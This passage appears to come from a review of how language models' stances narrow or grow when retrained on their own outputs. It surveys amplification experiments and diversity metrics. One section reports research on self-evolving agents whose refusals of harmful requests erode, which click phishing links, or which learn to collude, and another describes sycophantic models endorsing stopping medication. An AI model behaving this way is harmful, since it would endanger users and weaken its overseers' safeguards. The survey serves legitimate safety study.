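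The theorem does not specify which answer will be the favourite. A model that starts with 50% for "report" and 30% for "talk to the friend" has the same κ₀ as one with those shares reversed. Both models become nearly certain, but they settle on opposite stances. On a contested question, the convergence that Fu and colleagues count as success is therefore narrowing towards whichever stance the model initially favoured.

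The bound still depends partly on initial confidence, because it also contains the lowest confidence the model has on any prompt in any round, including the start. The proof requires this number to stay above zero and the favourite to keep a clear lead over its nearest rival. It also requires β to be no larger than roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of training pairs per round. With 10,000 pairs, that limit would be about 0.01, up to a constant factor, far below the value of β at which a fixed reference could stop the growth in our example.

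Fu and colleagues suggest that this process protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The proof supports this only if "flawed" means unsure. If a model's most likely answer is biased, the same process will make the model more certain of that answer.

Rewarding a model for agreement among its own answers has a similar effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied methods that train a model on problems with checkable answers without giving it the correct ones. Some of these methods reward the answer that most of the model's attempts agree on, and others reward the model's confidence. The researchers show theoretically that all these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, which means that answers it already favoured become more likely. In their experiments, performance improved at first and then fell, and the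 model's initial tendencies determined when the fall began.

This sharpening can help on a mathematics problem if the model's most common answer is correct. The theft dilemma has no answer that can be checked as correct, so selection would favour the most common answer only because it is common. The study by He and colleagues excludes general self-rewarding loops like Yuan's, and its experiments don't measure stances.

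The 50–30–20 example also considers one question in isolation. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows why many questions may behave differently. In his simplest case, the model answers a two-sided question three times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. If p is the probability of one side, the average push toward it is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The shift is zero when the model's answers to a question are evenly split, largest when about 79% of them agree, and close to zero again near 100%. The answers to each question therefore move toward the current majority answer and then stop changing.

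But the model uses the same weights to answer every dilemma. Suppose it mostly advises reporting in half of the dilemmas and silence in the rest. If training strengthens a general tendency to involve an authority, it will shift the answers in all of them. The model might then advise reporting everywhere, even where it initially favoured silence.

In Ding's theory, the number of questions determines which process dominates. With more questions, each one gets a smaller share of the training and settles more slowly, while the shared tendency still grows at the same rate. Above a critical number, all the questions converge on one answer. This fits a finding by He and colleagues that training remained stable on up to 128 problems but failed on 512 or more.

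Uncertain models are more vulnerable to this kind of collapse. According to Ding's formula, a model that splits 60–40 on each dilemma collapses with about a fifth as many dilemmas as one that splits 70–30. If the model starts above 79% on each, a small shared push fades however many dilemmas there are.

Ding tested the idea on a small language-model-like network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. However, his predictions from measurements of the initial network underestimated how often collapse would happen, partly because the connections between questions changed during training. We therefore can't use the formula to calculate a safe number of social dilemmas, but it gives a reason to doubt that each dilemma would keep its initial majority.

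### Spread times agreement

Biologists have long used a general way to describe the effect of selection. The Price equation says that, when some members of a population leave more copies than others, the average of a trait changes by

covariance(copies, trait) / average number of copies + average change during copying

In our loop, the members are candidate answers, the trait might be whether an answer advises reporting, and the number of copies is how often an answer enters the training set. The last term is the average difference between the kept answers and what the retrained model produces, weighted by the number of copies.

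The breeder's equation puts the same idea more simply as

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the trait's average among the kept answers minus its average among all candidates. Heritability is the fraction of this difference that the next generation inherits, which here means how fully retraining reproduces the kept answers.

For a judging loop, the selection differential is roughly

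spread of the candidates × agreement between the judge and the trait

Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' trait scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Strictly, there is also a third factor, which measures how selective the judge is. When the judge keeps two of six candidates and its scores follow a bell curve, this factor is about 0.95, which is close enough to 1 to ignore. It rises to about 2.1 if the judge keeps only the best of 32.

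Suppose we score "report" as 1 and the quieter answer as 0. When 70% of the answers are "report", the spread is 0.46, so a judge with an agreement of 0.2 should raise that share by about 9 points in the next round. At 95% the spread is only 0.22, and the same agreement adds about 4 points. At 100% there is no spread, so selection by any judge leaves the share unchanged.

In July 2026, a researcher tested this view in a five-week project with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned them to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers per prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The researcher then trained the model on the kept answers with supervised fine-tuning and used separate prompts to measure the trait. For gambling, the measure was the share of answers that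 chose the risky option. For code, the trained model answered three fixed questions about its coding habits, and the original model scored how insecure those answers were.

After a round, the model's trait score was usually close to the average of the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, using that average to predict the score gave a mean error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 when assuming no change. In 367 rounds with judge scores available, spread times agreement explained 80% of the variance in the selection differential.

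The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the Price equation is true by definition and the researcher calculated agreement from the judge's actual scores in that round. Forecasting whole runs was a harder test, because the researcher measured spread, agreement and the candidates' average only in the first round, then applied the rule repeatedly with those values. The mean error in a run's final trait score was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The traits moved mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off.

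The researcher also added random errors when measuring the trait, choosing the answers and retraining the model. The simulated runs then changed direction about as often as the real ones (1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20) and ended about as far apart. The real final scores had a standard deviation of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many runs probably ended near one extreme or the other. For the gambling trait, a score near an extreme means the model almost always made the same choice, which is narrowing as well as drift. The simulation's ranges for final scores were slightly too wide, containing 89% of scores instead of the intended 80%.

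Two interventions changed spread and agreement separately. In one run, the candidates had become so alike that the trait stopped moving. The researcher restored the spread by adding answers from the original model, and the judge could then move the trait again. In another run, the model had become almost completely risk-seeking. The researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, and the trend reversed. Each intervention was tested in a single experiment, so the results only suggest that changing spread or agreement might work more generally.

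The first intervention can work much more slowly in a real loop than under the ideal formula. Suppose the model advises reporting in 99.9% of its answers, and the developer brings in neighbours who prefer the quieter answer in 62% of comparisons. With β at 0.5 and a renewed reference, the model would return to an even split in about seven rounds under the ideal formula. But with ten answers per dilemma, the quieter answer would appear in only about 1% of dilemmas. In the rest, the neighbours could only choose between different ways of advising the user to report. A model that quickly lost a stance under one judge can therefore take a long time to recover it under another.

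In the experiment, the first round also didn't fully determine the rest. The judge's agreement with the trait changed as the candidates changed, which caused most of the remaining forecast error. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, this shift sent some traits up and others down. The project covered only two traits, small models, short runs and SFT, and neither trait was a contested moral question like the theft dilemma. It also measured only the average of each trait, which can hide narrowing on individual questions.

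## Experiments on whether leanings grow from round to round

In theory, a leaning should grow if the judge favours it. If the model only copies its own answers, the leaning should stay roughly the same, apart from chance and the effects of how the answers are sampled. Most experiments that track a leaning through several rounds of retraining had no judge that compared the content of answers, so they mainly test whether copying alone can make a leaning grow.

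### Political articles by GPT-2

The best-known evidence that leanings grow from round to round comes from *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-2, a small and now very old OpenAI model, was repeatedly retrained on political news articles it had generated. The researchers began with 1,518 American news articles, a third each from outlets that the organisation AllSides rates as left, centre and right. GPT-2 trained on these articles is generation 0. To produce its own version of each article, it was given the headline and successive 64-token blocks of the original, and it predicted 64 tokens after each block (a token is a word or part of one). The 1,518 new articles were used to train generation 1, and the process continued to generation 10 without a judge evaluating the articles. The researchers call this successive fine-tuning, but don't specify whether each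 generation started from the previous generation's weights or from the original GPT-2.

A classifier trained on other human-written articles labelled the generated ones. Before this training, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles leaned right and about 5% leaned left. Generation 0 was trained on a balanced set, yet 53.7% of its articles leaned right. The share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. Roughly a third of the articles were centrist throughout, so the left-leaning ones nearly disappeared. If we treat the three labels as stances, the effective number of stances fell from about 2.6 to about 2.

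This is amplification and narrowing without a judge, but the way the researchers generated the articles may explain much of it. They made the results reproducible by using deterministic generation, which removes randomness from the choice of words. A small lead in probability can then become a large lead in output, as with the classifier that labels every healthcare worker a nurse. GPT-2 also wrote only one article per prompt, so the result concerns variety across topics and can't show whether the model would have covered the same story from several angles if asked repeatedly.

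The text also became repetitive. One article began as a left-leaning piece on why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration. By generation 4 it repeated that he was "a man of action", and the classifier gave it a 99.5% probability of leaning right. By generation 10 it was mostly the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. The classifier was trained on real newspapers, so its scores may not be reliable for such text.

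Wang, Wu and colleagues then tried to stop the political leaning from growing. Training for five times as many passes over the data helped only in early generations and made the text worse. Mixing a random 10% of the original articles into each round, or keeping all earlier data, prevented both the collapse in text quality and the growth of the leaning. In generation 10, the right-leaning share was 41.9% with the original articles mixed in and 42.7% with all earlier data kept, both lower than in generation 0.

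The paper's evidence that a leaning can grow without collapse comes from a second experiment, which started with 1,518 articles from centre outlets only. With 10% of the original articles mixed in, text quality held up, but the centre-leaning share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten generations. However, the preserved articles were all centre-leaning, so each round taught the model the same leaning again, and the rise brought its output closer to the human data. The experiment shows that mixing in human articles doesn't protect variety if those articles are one-sided. It is weaker evidence that a leaning grows because a model is retrained on its own output.

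In the first version of their paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported that mixing in real articles and accumulating data both mitigate bias amplification as well as collapse, which fits the results for the balanced articles. In the version published in December 2025, they instead emphasised that bias amplification persists even when collapse is mitigated, which fits the results for the centre-only articles.

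They also offer a simulation in which a leaning grows without sampling error. In each round they fit a curve to 100,000 points drawn from the previous curve, weighting each point by its probability under that curve. The curve becomes more peaked each round, but without the weights it stays the same. Weighting each point by its own probability in effect squares the probabilities, much like a model that rewards its own most likely answers. The simulation therefore assumes the sharpening it is meant to explain, and it remains an open question whether ordinary fine-tuning behaves this way.

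Finally, they looked for neurons whose weights changed in step with the political leaning or the text quality across 66 trained models. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 correlated with the leaning, 1,033 with quality and 389 with both. They take the limited overlap as a sign that bias and collapse have different mechanisms. Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 363 neurons by chance, which is close to the observed 389. This supports their reading, although correlations can't establish that either set of neurons caused bias or collapse.

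### Gender gaps in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and directly compared restarted and continual loops. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies, which the researchers used as training data, with no judge. In one design, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the other, it wrote a new one after seeing three real examples.

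The main test measured whether the model recognises professions equally well for men and women. The model reads a real biography and chooses between the person's true profession and a similar one, such as physician instead of nurse. For each profession, the researchers subtracted the success rate on women's biographies from the rate on men's, then squared these differences and averaged them. After training on human text, the average was 13.18. The model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

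| Loop | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continual, real openings | 15.84 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Continual, real examples | 16.36 | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| Restarted, real openings | 17.51 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| Restarted, real examples | 16.39 | 18.90 | 37.3% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the gap grows more slowly and less consistently in restarted loops. That fits the runs with real openings, where the gap peaked at 20.37 in the continual loop and 18.34 in the restarted one. But in the runs with real examples, the restarted loop ended with the larger gap. By then the continual model was scoring no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so its gap may have narrowed because the model was getting worse at the task for everyone.

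They also argue that bias appears before ordinary signs of collapse. Part of their evidence is that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and perplexity can improve just because a model's output becomes easier to predict. The restarted loop with real openings is stronger evidence. After one round, its gap had risen by a third while its MMLU score was unchanged. Over the next four rounds, however, the gap moved up and down without a clear trend, which looks more like a single jump than growth from round to round.

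In the continual loop with real openings, the model's recognition of several professions shifted toward existing stereotypes. It became relatively better at recognising nurses when they were women and professors when they were men. This is a leaning that grew, but it is a difference in recognition, not a stance on a contested question. The main tables also give only one figure per round, without error bars, for one very small model, so the smaller shifts may be noise.

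### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues studied a wider range of leanings in models of up to 70 billion parameters, and mostly found no growth. They planted seven traits:

- mystical bliss
- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- a tendency to give reckless financial advice, which they call "misalignment"
- pessimism about Nvidia's shares

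In the SFT experiments, a small set of seed examples gave the model its trait. The model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal decisions, and a fresh copy of the initial model was trained on all the answers, without any selection. GPT-4o-mini scored each new model's answers for the trait and for coherence.

With enough data, traits persisted without growing. The bliss score stayed roughly constant when the model wrote 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds with enough seed examples. With less data, small changes in the setup could reverse the result. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

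This pattern fits random gains and losses. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 answers will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 2 in a sample of 1,000. A few rounds of small samples can therefore produce an occasional rise of 15 points, the threshold for amplification, by chance alone. Each round of imitation also loses some of the trait, so decay should be more common than growth.

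To test whether the growth was repeatable, the researchers used new random seeds to rerun the runs where it had occurred. When they kept the same seed model, the growth recurred in 0 of 10 repeats for one lucky setting and 5 of 10 for one sycophancy setting. When they also retrained the seed model, it did not recur in either setting. Across all repeats, which covered several settings for each trait, growth occurred in 43 of 170 runs with the original seed model and 1 of 170 with a retrained one.

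Hopelessness accounts for 36 of those 43 runs. It grew in 36 of 60 repeats with the original seed model, which is too often for chance alone. Some seed models apparently had a real tendency to become more hopeless. This may be because the amplified models fell into loops such as "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and repeated phrases are easy for the next model to learn and reproduce.

The near-total absence of growth with retrained seed models is also weak evidence that a firmly established trait would not grow. The researchers had chosen barely enough seed examples to give the model a certain level of the trait. For hopelessness, 14 examples reached the 5% threshold and 16 reached the 40% threshold. A retrained seed model often failed to pick up the trait at all, so there was nothing to amplify. Those runs show how hard it was to plant the trait with so few examples.

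In another set of experiments, the models wrote documents instead of answers by continuing neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". The next copy of the initial model was then trained on these documents. The experiments tested the bliss, misalignment and Nvidia traits in four models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 runs met the criterion for amplification. In the clearest examples, the trait grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. This growth sometimes recurred with other batch sizes and learning rates, so it was not purely due to chance.

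These counts can miss slow growth. A steady rise of 2 points per round would reach only 12 points after six rounds and would not count, although it could matter greatly over 20 rounds. The criterion also uses the highest score from the fourth round on, so it will sometimes count a temporary peak as growth.

When traits did grow in these experiments, the models usually became less coherent. One model with the "lucky" trait reached almost the maximum trait score by producing little except emojis associated with luck. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a natural protection, because a developer would notice it. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because the amplified models stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Their answers also settled into templates of the form "You're not just X, you're Y"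 and never pushed back. Such a model has probably narrowed in its stances as well as its style, and its users might not complain.

### Preference training with a built-in direction

The results were very different with DPO. Roe and colleagues planted four of the traits in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then ran continual loops with 40 to 160 pairs per round and β between 0.025 and 0.4. The bliss and lucky traits grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The models mostly remained coherent according to GPT-4o-mini, though their sentences became much shorter.

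In the bliss and lucky runs, trait scores in the early rounds were nearly the same as the initial model's, but in some runs the trait later reached an extreme. A developer who tested the model after the first round might therefore have found no leaning to worry about. The researchers suggest that DPO can pick up differences between successive models that don't show up in the trait score.

Variety of wording, measured by the branching factor, initially rose along with the trait. The branching factor estimates how many plausible next words the model has at each point in an answer. Like the effective number of stances, it is the exponential of an entropy, but it counts words instead of positions. It rose in all the lucky runs where the trait grew, then fell sharply after the second or third round in three runs with low β and plenty of data, which also became incoherent. Even while the branching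 factor rises, the model may only be finding new ways to tell people that they are lucky.

Restarting from the initial model each round removed nearly all of the growth. The exception was a run with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores stopped rising after the second round. But carrying the weights forward seems to matter mainly when the training also pushes in a consistent direction. The document experiment showed no significant growth when run as a continual loop. For hopelessness under SFT, growth recurred in 16 of 30 continual repeats and 20 of 30 restarted ones.

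In the DPO experiments, the researchers supplied that direction themselves by always labelling the newest model's answers as chosen and an older model's as rejected. Roe and colleagues point out that a trait can be expected to grow whenever the older model shows less of it.

The experiment therefore shows what continual DPO does with a consistent preference for the newest model, but not that such a preference would arise. The researchers justify this assumption on the grounds that users may favour traits such as flattery or warmth, and that their tastes may drift toward whatever the models already do. Simulated neighbours might be far less consistent. If they preferred the newer answer in 62% of pairs, the other 38% would push the opposite way at the start of a round, leaving about a quarter of the push that the fixed labels provide.

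Many social loops don't compare new answers with old ones. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the current model writes both answers in a pair, so the direction of any change has to come from the judge. Ren and colleagues' experiments are closer to that case because a language model ranked the answers, but they concern length rather than values. The obvious next experiment would repeat Roe and colleagues' continual loop with simulated peers choosing between answers from the same model. A control run with randomly assigned labels would show how much the trait moves when nothing favours it.

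Roe and colleagues also list limits that apply to all their experiments. The datasets were small, every conversation had a single turn, and the models came from only two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3. They used 12 questions per trait and scored the answers with a relatively weak judge. They chose open-ended prompts that gave the traits plenty of room to appear, which they believe made amplification more likely. In the theft dilemma, where the choice is narrower, a trait like mystical bliss might change the tone of the advice without changing the decision.

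### When feedback changes who uses the model

A leaning can also grow because the model's behaviour changes the data it is next trained on. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, give the example of a model that serves one group of users badly. That group asks it fewer questions, so the next round contains less data from them. The researchers had no access to real records of user preferences, so they simulated this feedback and retrained models on synthetic data. They studied three tasks and two kinds of loop, ordinary retraining and incremental fine-tuning.

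Their main finding is that preference bias increased while disparate bias decreased. Preference bias usually means a tendency to favour one group or kind of content, and disparate bias usually means a difference in how well the model serves different groups.

A hypothetical version of the theft dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose shop owners at first find the model's advice useful 80% of the time and shop workers 60% of the time. After several rounds, the model advises reporting in nearly every case, and the figures are 70% for owners and 65% for workers. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 20 points to 5, but the model leans more strongly toward reporting. A developer who monitored only the gap would think the loop was making the model fairer.

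The preference bias was amplified as the weights were retrained. But the feedback came from a rule that the researchers controlled, not from a panel of simulated people reading the answers. The result is therefore good evidence that feedback can strengthen a leaning by changing the supply of training data. The strength of the effect with real users would depend on whether they leave in the way the rule assumes.

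### Caution that wears away

Some studies of repeated self-improvement report that models become less safe. In most of them, a tendency the model started with weakens, although these studies are often cited alongside work on bias amplification.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined several systems that retrain their own weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them, while a program checks the solutions. AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks to train on. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by concentrating on the steps where it recently failed. The training is guided by success at the task, rather than by approval or disapproval from peers or users.

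All of the models trained with Absolute-Zero and AgentGen scored lower on safety tests after self-training than before. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 training steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests trended clearly downward. SEAgent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

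This is drift in the weights over many small rounds, and it counts as erosion because the models started out more cautious. Their caution faded because nothing in the training rewarded it. The tests don't show whether stances narrowed, since a falling refusal rate makes a model more uniform if it drops from half of harmful requests to none, but less uniform if it drops from all to half. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken refusals, so showing that the self-generated coding problems caused the change would require a comparison with human-written ones.

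Shao and colleagues also tested agents that change only their memory. A coding agent based on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model summarised its own experience over three rounds, then worked with those notes in its prompt. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. This drop is larger and more precisely reported than those from self-training, but because the weights never changed, deleting the notes would presumably restore the original behaviour.

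The same distinction applies to *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first trained some of their models with DPO or GRPO to behave in a desired way, but in the rounds that followed they only added the record of past choices and rewards to the prompt. In one experiment, a model could solve mathematics problems by reasoning directly, for a penalty of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7. On easy problems, the tool rarely helped enough to justify the larger penalty. The researchers gave models a growing history of easy problems and then tested them on hard ones, where the tool often helped.

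With no history, the GRPO-trained model used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems. With five rounds of history, it did so on 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Tool use by the corresponding model without this training fell from 45.2% to 24.8%, so the trained habit disappeared completely and the trained model ended up using the tool less than the untrained one. The trained model's effective number of choices fell from 1.98 to 1.58, but its choices narrowed toward not using the tool, the opposite of its initial leaning. Although calculator use is hardly a value, this is a clear case of narrowing without amplification.

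In Han and colleagues' second, more social experiment, eight agents decided at the same time whether to collude, and each saw what all the others had done and earned. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. When success needed four colluders, training against collusion cut the rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO, but the rate then climbed again over three rounds. When success needed six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged further attempts.

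The payoffs therefore determined where the agents ended up, rather than their initial leaning, and observing each other sped up the change. In the theft dilemma, simulated neighbours who rewarded silence could similarly weaken a model's tendency to advise reporting. Han and colleagues' experiments suggest that this might happen within a few rounds of conversation, before any retraining.

### The results side by side

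The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the studies tested different influences on the model. In the table, "none" under "Judge" means that the model was trained on all the generated text.

| Study | Loop | Judge | Rounds | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues, balanced articles | weights retrained, restart not specified | none | 10 | amplification, with right-leaning articles rising from 53.7% to a peak of 67.6% as the text collapsed |
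| Wang, Wu and colleagues, centre articles with 10% real data | weights retrained, restart not specified | none | 10 | amplification, with centre-leaning articles rising from 72.9% to 88.2% and text quality preserved |
| Proskurina and colleagues | continual and restarted | none | 5 | gender gap wider at first in all four loops, then mixed |
| Roe and colleagues, SFT | mostly restarted | none | up to 20 | mostly persistence or decay, with fragile exceptions |
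| Roe and colleagues, documents | restarted | none | 4 or more | amplification in 12 of 270 runs |
| Roe and colleagues, continual DPO | continual | fixed labels favouring the newest model | 4 or more | reliable amplification for some traits |
| Roe and colleagues, restarted DPO | restarted | fixed labels favouring the newest model | 4 or more | mostly no amplification |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues | retraining and incremental fine-tuning | simulated user feedback that changes the data | repeated | preference bias up, disparate bias down |
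| Shao and colleagues, self-training | weights retrained on self-generated tasks | task success | 200 small steps in the longest test | erosion of safe behaviour |
| Han and colleagues | no retraining during the rounds, only a growing history in the prompt | fixed rewards from the environment | 5 for tool use, 3 for collusion | erosion of trained habits, except where collusion was hard |

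## Measuring variety in values, and what the measurements show

Most experiments on how models' leanings grow tracked an average, such as a sycophancy score or the share of right-leaning articles, which can hide a narrowing of values. Measuring how varied a model's sentences are can also hide it, since ten differently worded answers may all advise reporting a friend. To detect narrowing, a researcher has to group the answers by what they advise and count how many fall into each group.

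### Counting stances

The effective number of stances turns that count into one figure. Take the self-rewarding model that initially splits its advice 50–30–20 between reporting the friend, talking to him and replacing the money. The entropy of this split is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

and exp(1.03) is 2.8, so the advice is about as varied as an even split among 2.8 stances. The table also shows the model after three continual rounds and at the limit it approaches when the initial model stays the reference, followed by two unrelated splits.

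| Split of the answers | Stances that occur | Effective number | 1 / largest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–30–20, at the start | 3 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 82–15–4, after three continual rounds | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 66–24–11, limit with a fixed reference | 3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 80–10–5–5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 50–50 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A plain count of stances would not show the narrowing in the first three rows. But the effective number can also fail to show a loss, since a model that went from the fourth row to the fifth would lose two stances entirely while its effective number stayed at about 2.

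The three measures belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found that they can move in opposite directions in a self-training loop. After nine generations of retraining GPT-2 on its own text, sampled at a temperature of 1, a 13,000-word passage contained 24% fewer distinct words. Yet the Hill number based on the chance that two random words match had nearly doubled, because the most common words had become less dominant. At a temperature of 0.7 all the measures fell, and at 1.25 they all rose. The same opposite movement appeared when Srivastava trained the model on human text and its predictions improved, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of damage.

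Srivastava recommends reporting several of these numbers for a stated sample size, which also matters for stances. If a researcher draws five answers per question, a model that splits evenly between two stances will appear to have an effective number of 1.8 on average. A stance with a 10% share will be missing from 59% of such samples. Comparisons between rounds are therefore fair only if every round has the same number of answers per question.

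### Three kinds of variety

A developer also has to decide where variety should appear. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three aims:

- Overton pluralism means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, possibly within a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully taking on a particular perspective when asked to.
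- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as some target population would.

A loop can destroy one of these kinds of pluralism and leave another intact. Suppose the simulated neighbours give the highest ratings to answers that present both the case for reporting the friend and the case for talking to him first. A model that used to split 70–30 between the two might start giving the balanced answer every time. If we count "both" as a separate stance, the effective number falls from 1.84 to 1. The model would no longer match any divided population, but it would be more pluralistic in the Overton sense. If the neighbours instead disliked hedging, every answer might commit to one side, while the split across many answers could still match the public's.

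Steerable pluralism can survive when the other two are lost. A model that always advises reporting may still write a good case for silence if a user asks for one. It could lose this ability if the neighbours also rated its responses to such requests and marked down every defence of silence. The model might then refuse or add a lecture, even though its ordinary advice hadn't changed.

Matching a population can require narrowing. If 90% of people would report the friend and a model's answers are split evenly, moving the model to a 90–10 split makes the match perfect and cuts the effective number from 2 to 1.38.

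It is unclear which kind of pluralism ordinary training favours. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that current alignment methods are compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer answers usually mention a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues think that training on human preferences may push models towards Overton pluralism to the extent that users like answers of this kind, but they call for further study.

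### Survey questions and open answers

One way to measure a model's values is to ask it each survey question many times and record how its answers split. Two common question sets are OpinionQA, which uses questions from American opinion polls, and GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries. Both include human answers, so researchers can also measure how far the model's distribution of answers is from a population's.

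That distance is a poor measure of variety. If 60% of people would report the friend, a model that always advises reporting and a model that advises it 20% of the time are both 40 points off, but their effective numbers are 1 and 1.65.

Models' survey answers also depend on details that should not matter. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) tested 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question. The distribution of a model's answers sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God" or with the spelling of "organisation" with an s or a z. Models also chose "somewhat important" more often than "moderately important". In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the options shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the models tended to pick later options. The base model had only 3.5 billion parameters, which may partly explain the size of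 the effect.

Researchers usually account for option order by reversing the options for half of the samples and averaging the results. This corrects the average but can create false variety. A model that always picks the last option will appear to split evenly between two stances when it has none. Researchers should therefore also check whether the model favors the same answer in both orders. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues more generally that we can't reliably interpret a model's answers as values if they shift with changes that don't affect the question's meaning.

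Earlier answers can also influence later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) concludes that these effects differ between models, system prompts and even post-training releases of the same model. This is a particular problem for a retraining loop because every round produces a new release. If the researcher asks all the questions in one conversation, an apparent change in values may only be a change in how strongly the model follows its previous answers. Starting a new conversation for each question would avoid this.

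Researchers can also let the model answer freely and then classify the stance it takes, instead of using survey questions. Bhatia and colleagues' test set, V-PRISM, has 50 questions on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier dataset. Open-ended questions are closer to how people use models, and *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that questionnaires designed for people give a misleading picture of what models do.

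But classification can also distort measured variety. Bhatia and colleagues average GPT-4o's stance probabilities. If a model gives the same vague answer every time, and GPT-4o assigns 70% probability to support and 30% to neutral, the average is the same as for a model that clearly expresses support in 70% of its answers and neutrality in the rest. Using only the most likely label would avoid this, but it would hide the vagueness.

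The choice of labels also matters, because a "neutral" label can cover both a refusal and a careful account of the two sides. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) separates these with the labels "yes", "no", "both" and "other". With these labels, a researcher could tell whether a loop had taught the model to present both sides of the theft dilemma or to avoid the question.

### Variety of wording and ideas

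The best-known evidence that variety falls during iterative self-improvement comes from *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the models' own answers to mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. They judged the answers only by checking them against the known correct ones. They compared SFT on the correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a mixture of the two methods.

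Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off. To measure variety, the researchers drew 50 answers per problem from Mistral-7B and compared their phrases, their meanings and, in mathematics, their equations. All three kinds of variety fell over the rounds under every training method. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than SFT. (*DIVE*, a 2025 paper, found that a loop designed to preserve variety kept more of it than the plain loop in every round.)

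Variety fell among the incorrect answers as well as the correct ones. Wu and colleagues also found that, given up to 64 attempts, the model from the first round could already solve nearly all the problems that later models seemed to have learned to solve. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the right answer more often rather than from finding new ones, which is the kind of sharpening that theory predicts.

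A loop can also make some features of the text more common and others rarer. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained five small models on their own text for ten continual rounds and tracked 17 features of the language. In GPT-2's text, connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%, while question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Even so, the text looked richer on common summary measures, with longer words and a greater share of distinct words in each 100-word stretch.

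Liu argues that a construction's grammatical depth, the number of nested dependencies it needs, predicts its decline better than its rarity does. Across the five models, the rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with depth and 0.23 with frequency. A control run on human text showed almost no such pattern. But depth accounts for only about 29% of the variation in rank, and there are large exceptions. Exclamation marks need no grammar but almost vanished from GPT-2's text, while question marks became more common in one of the larger models.

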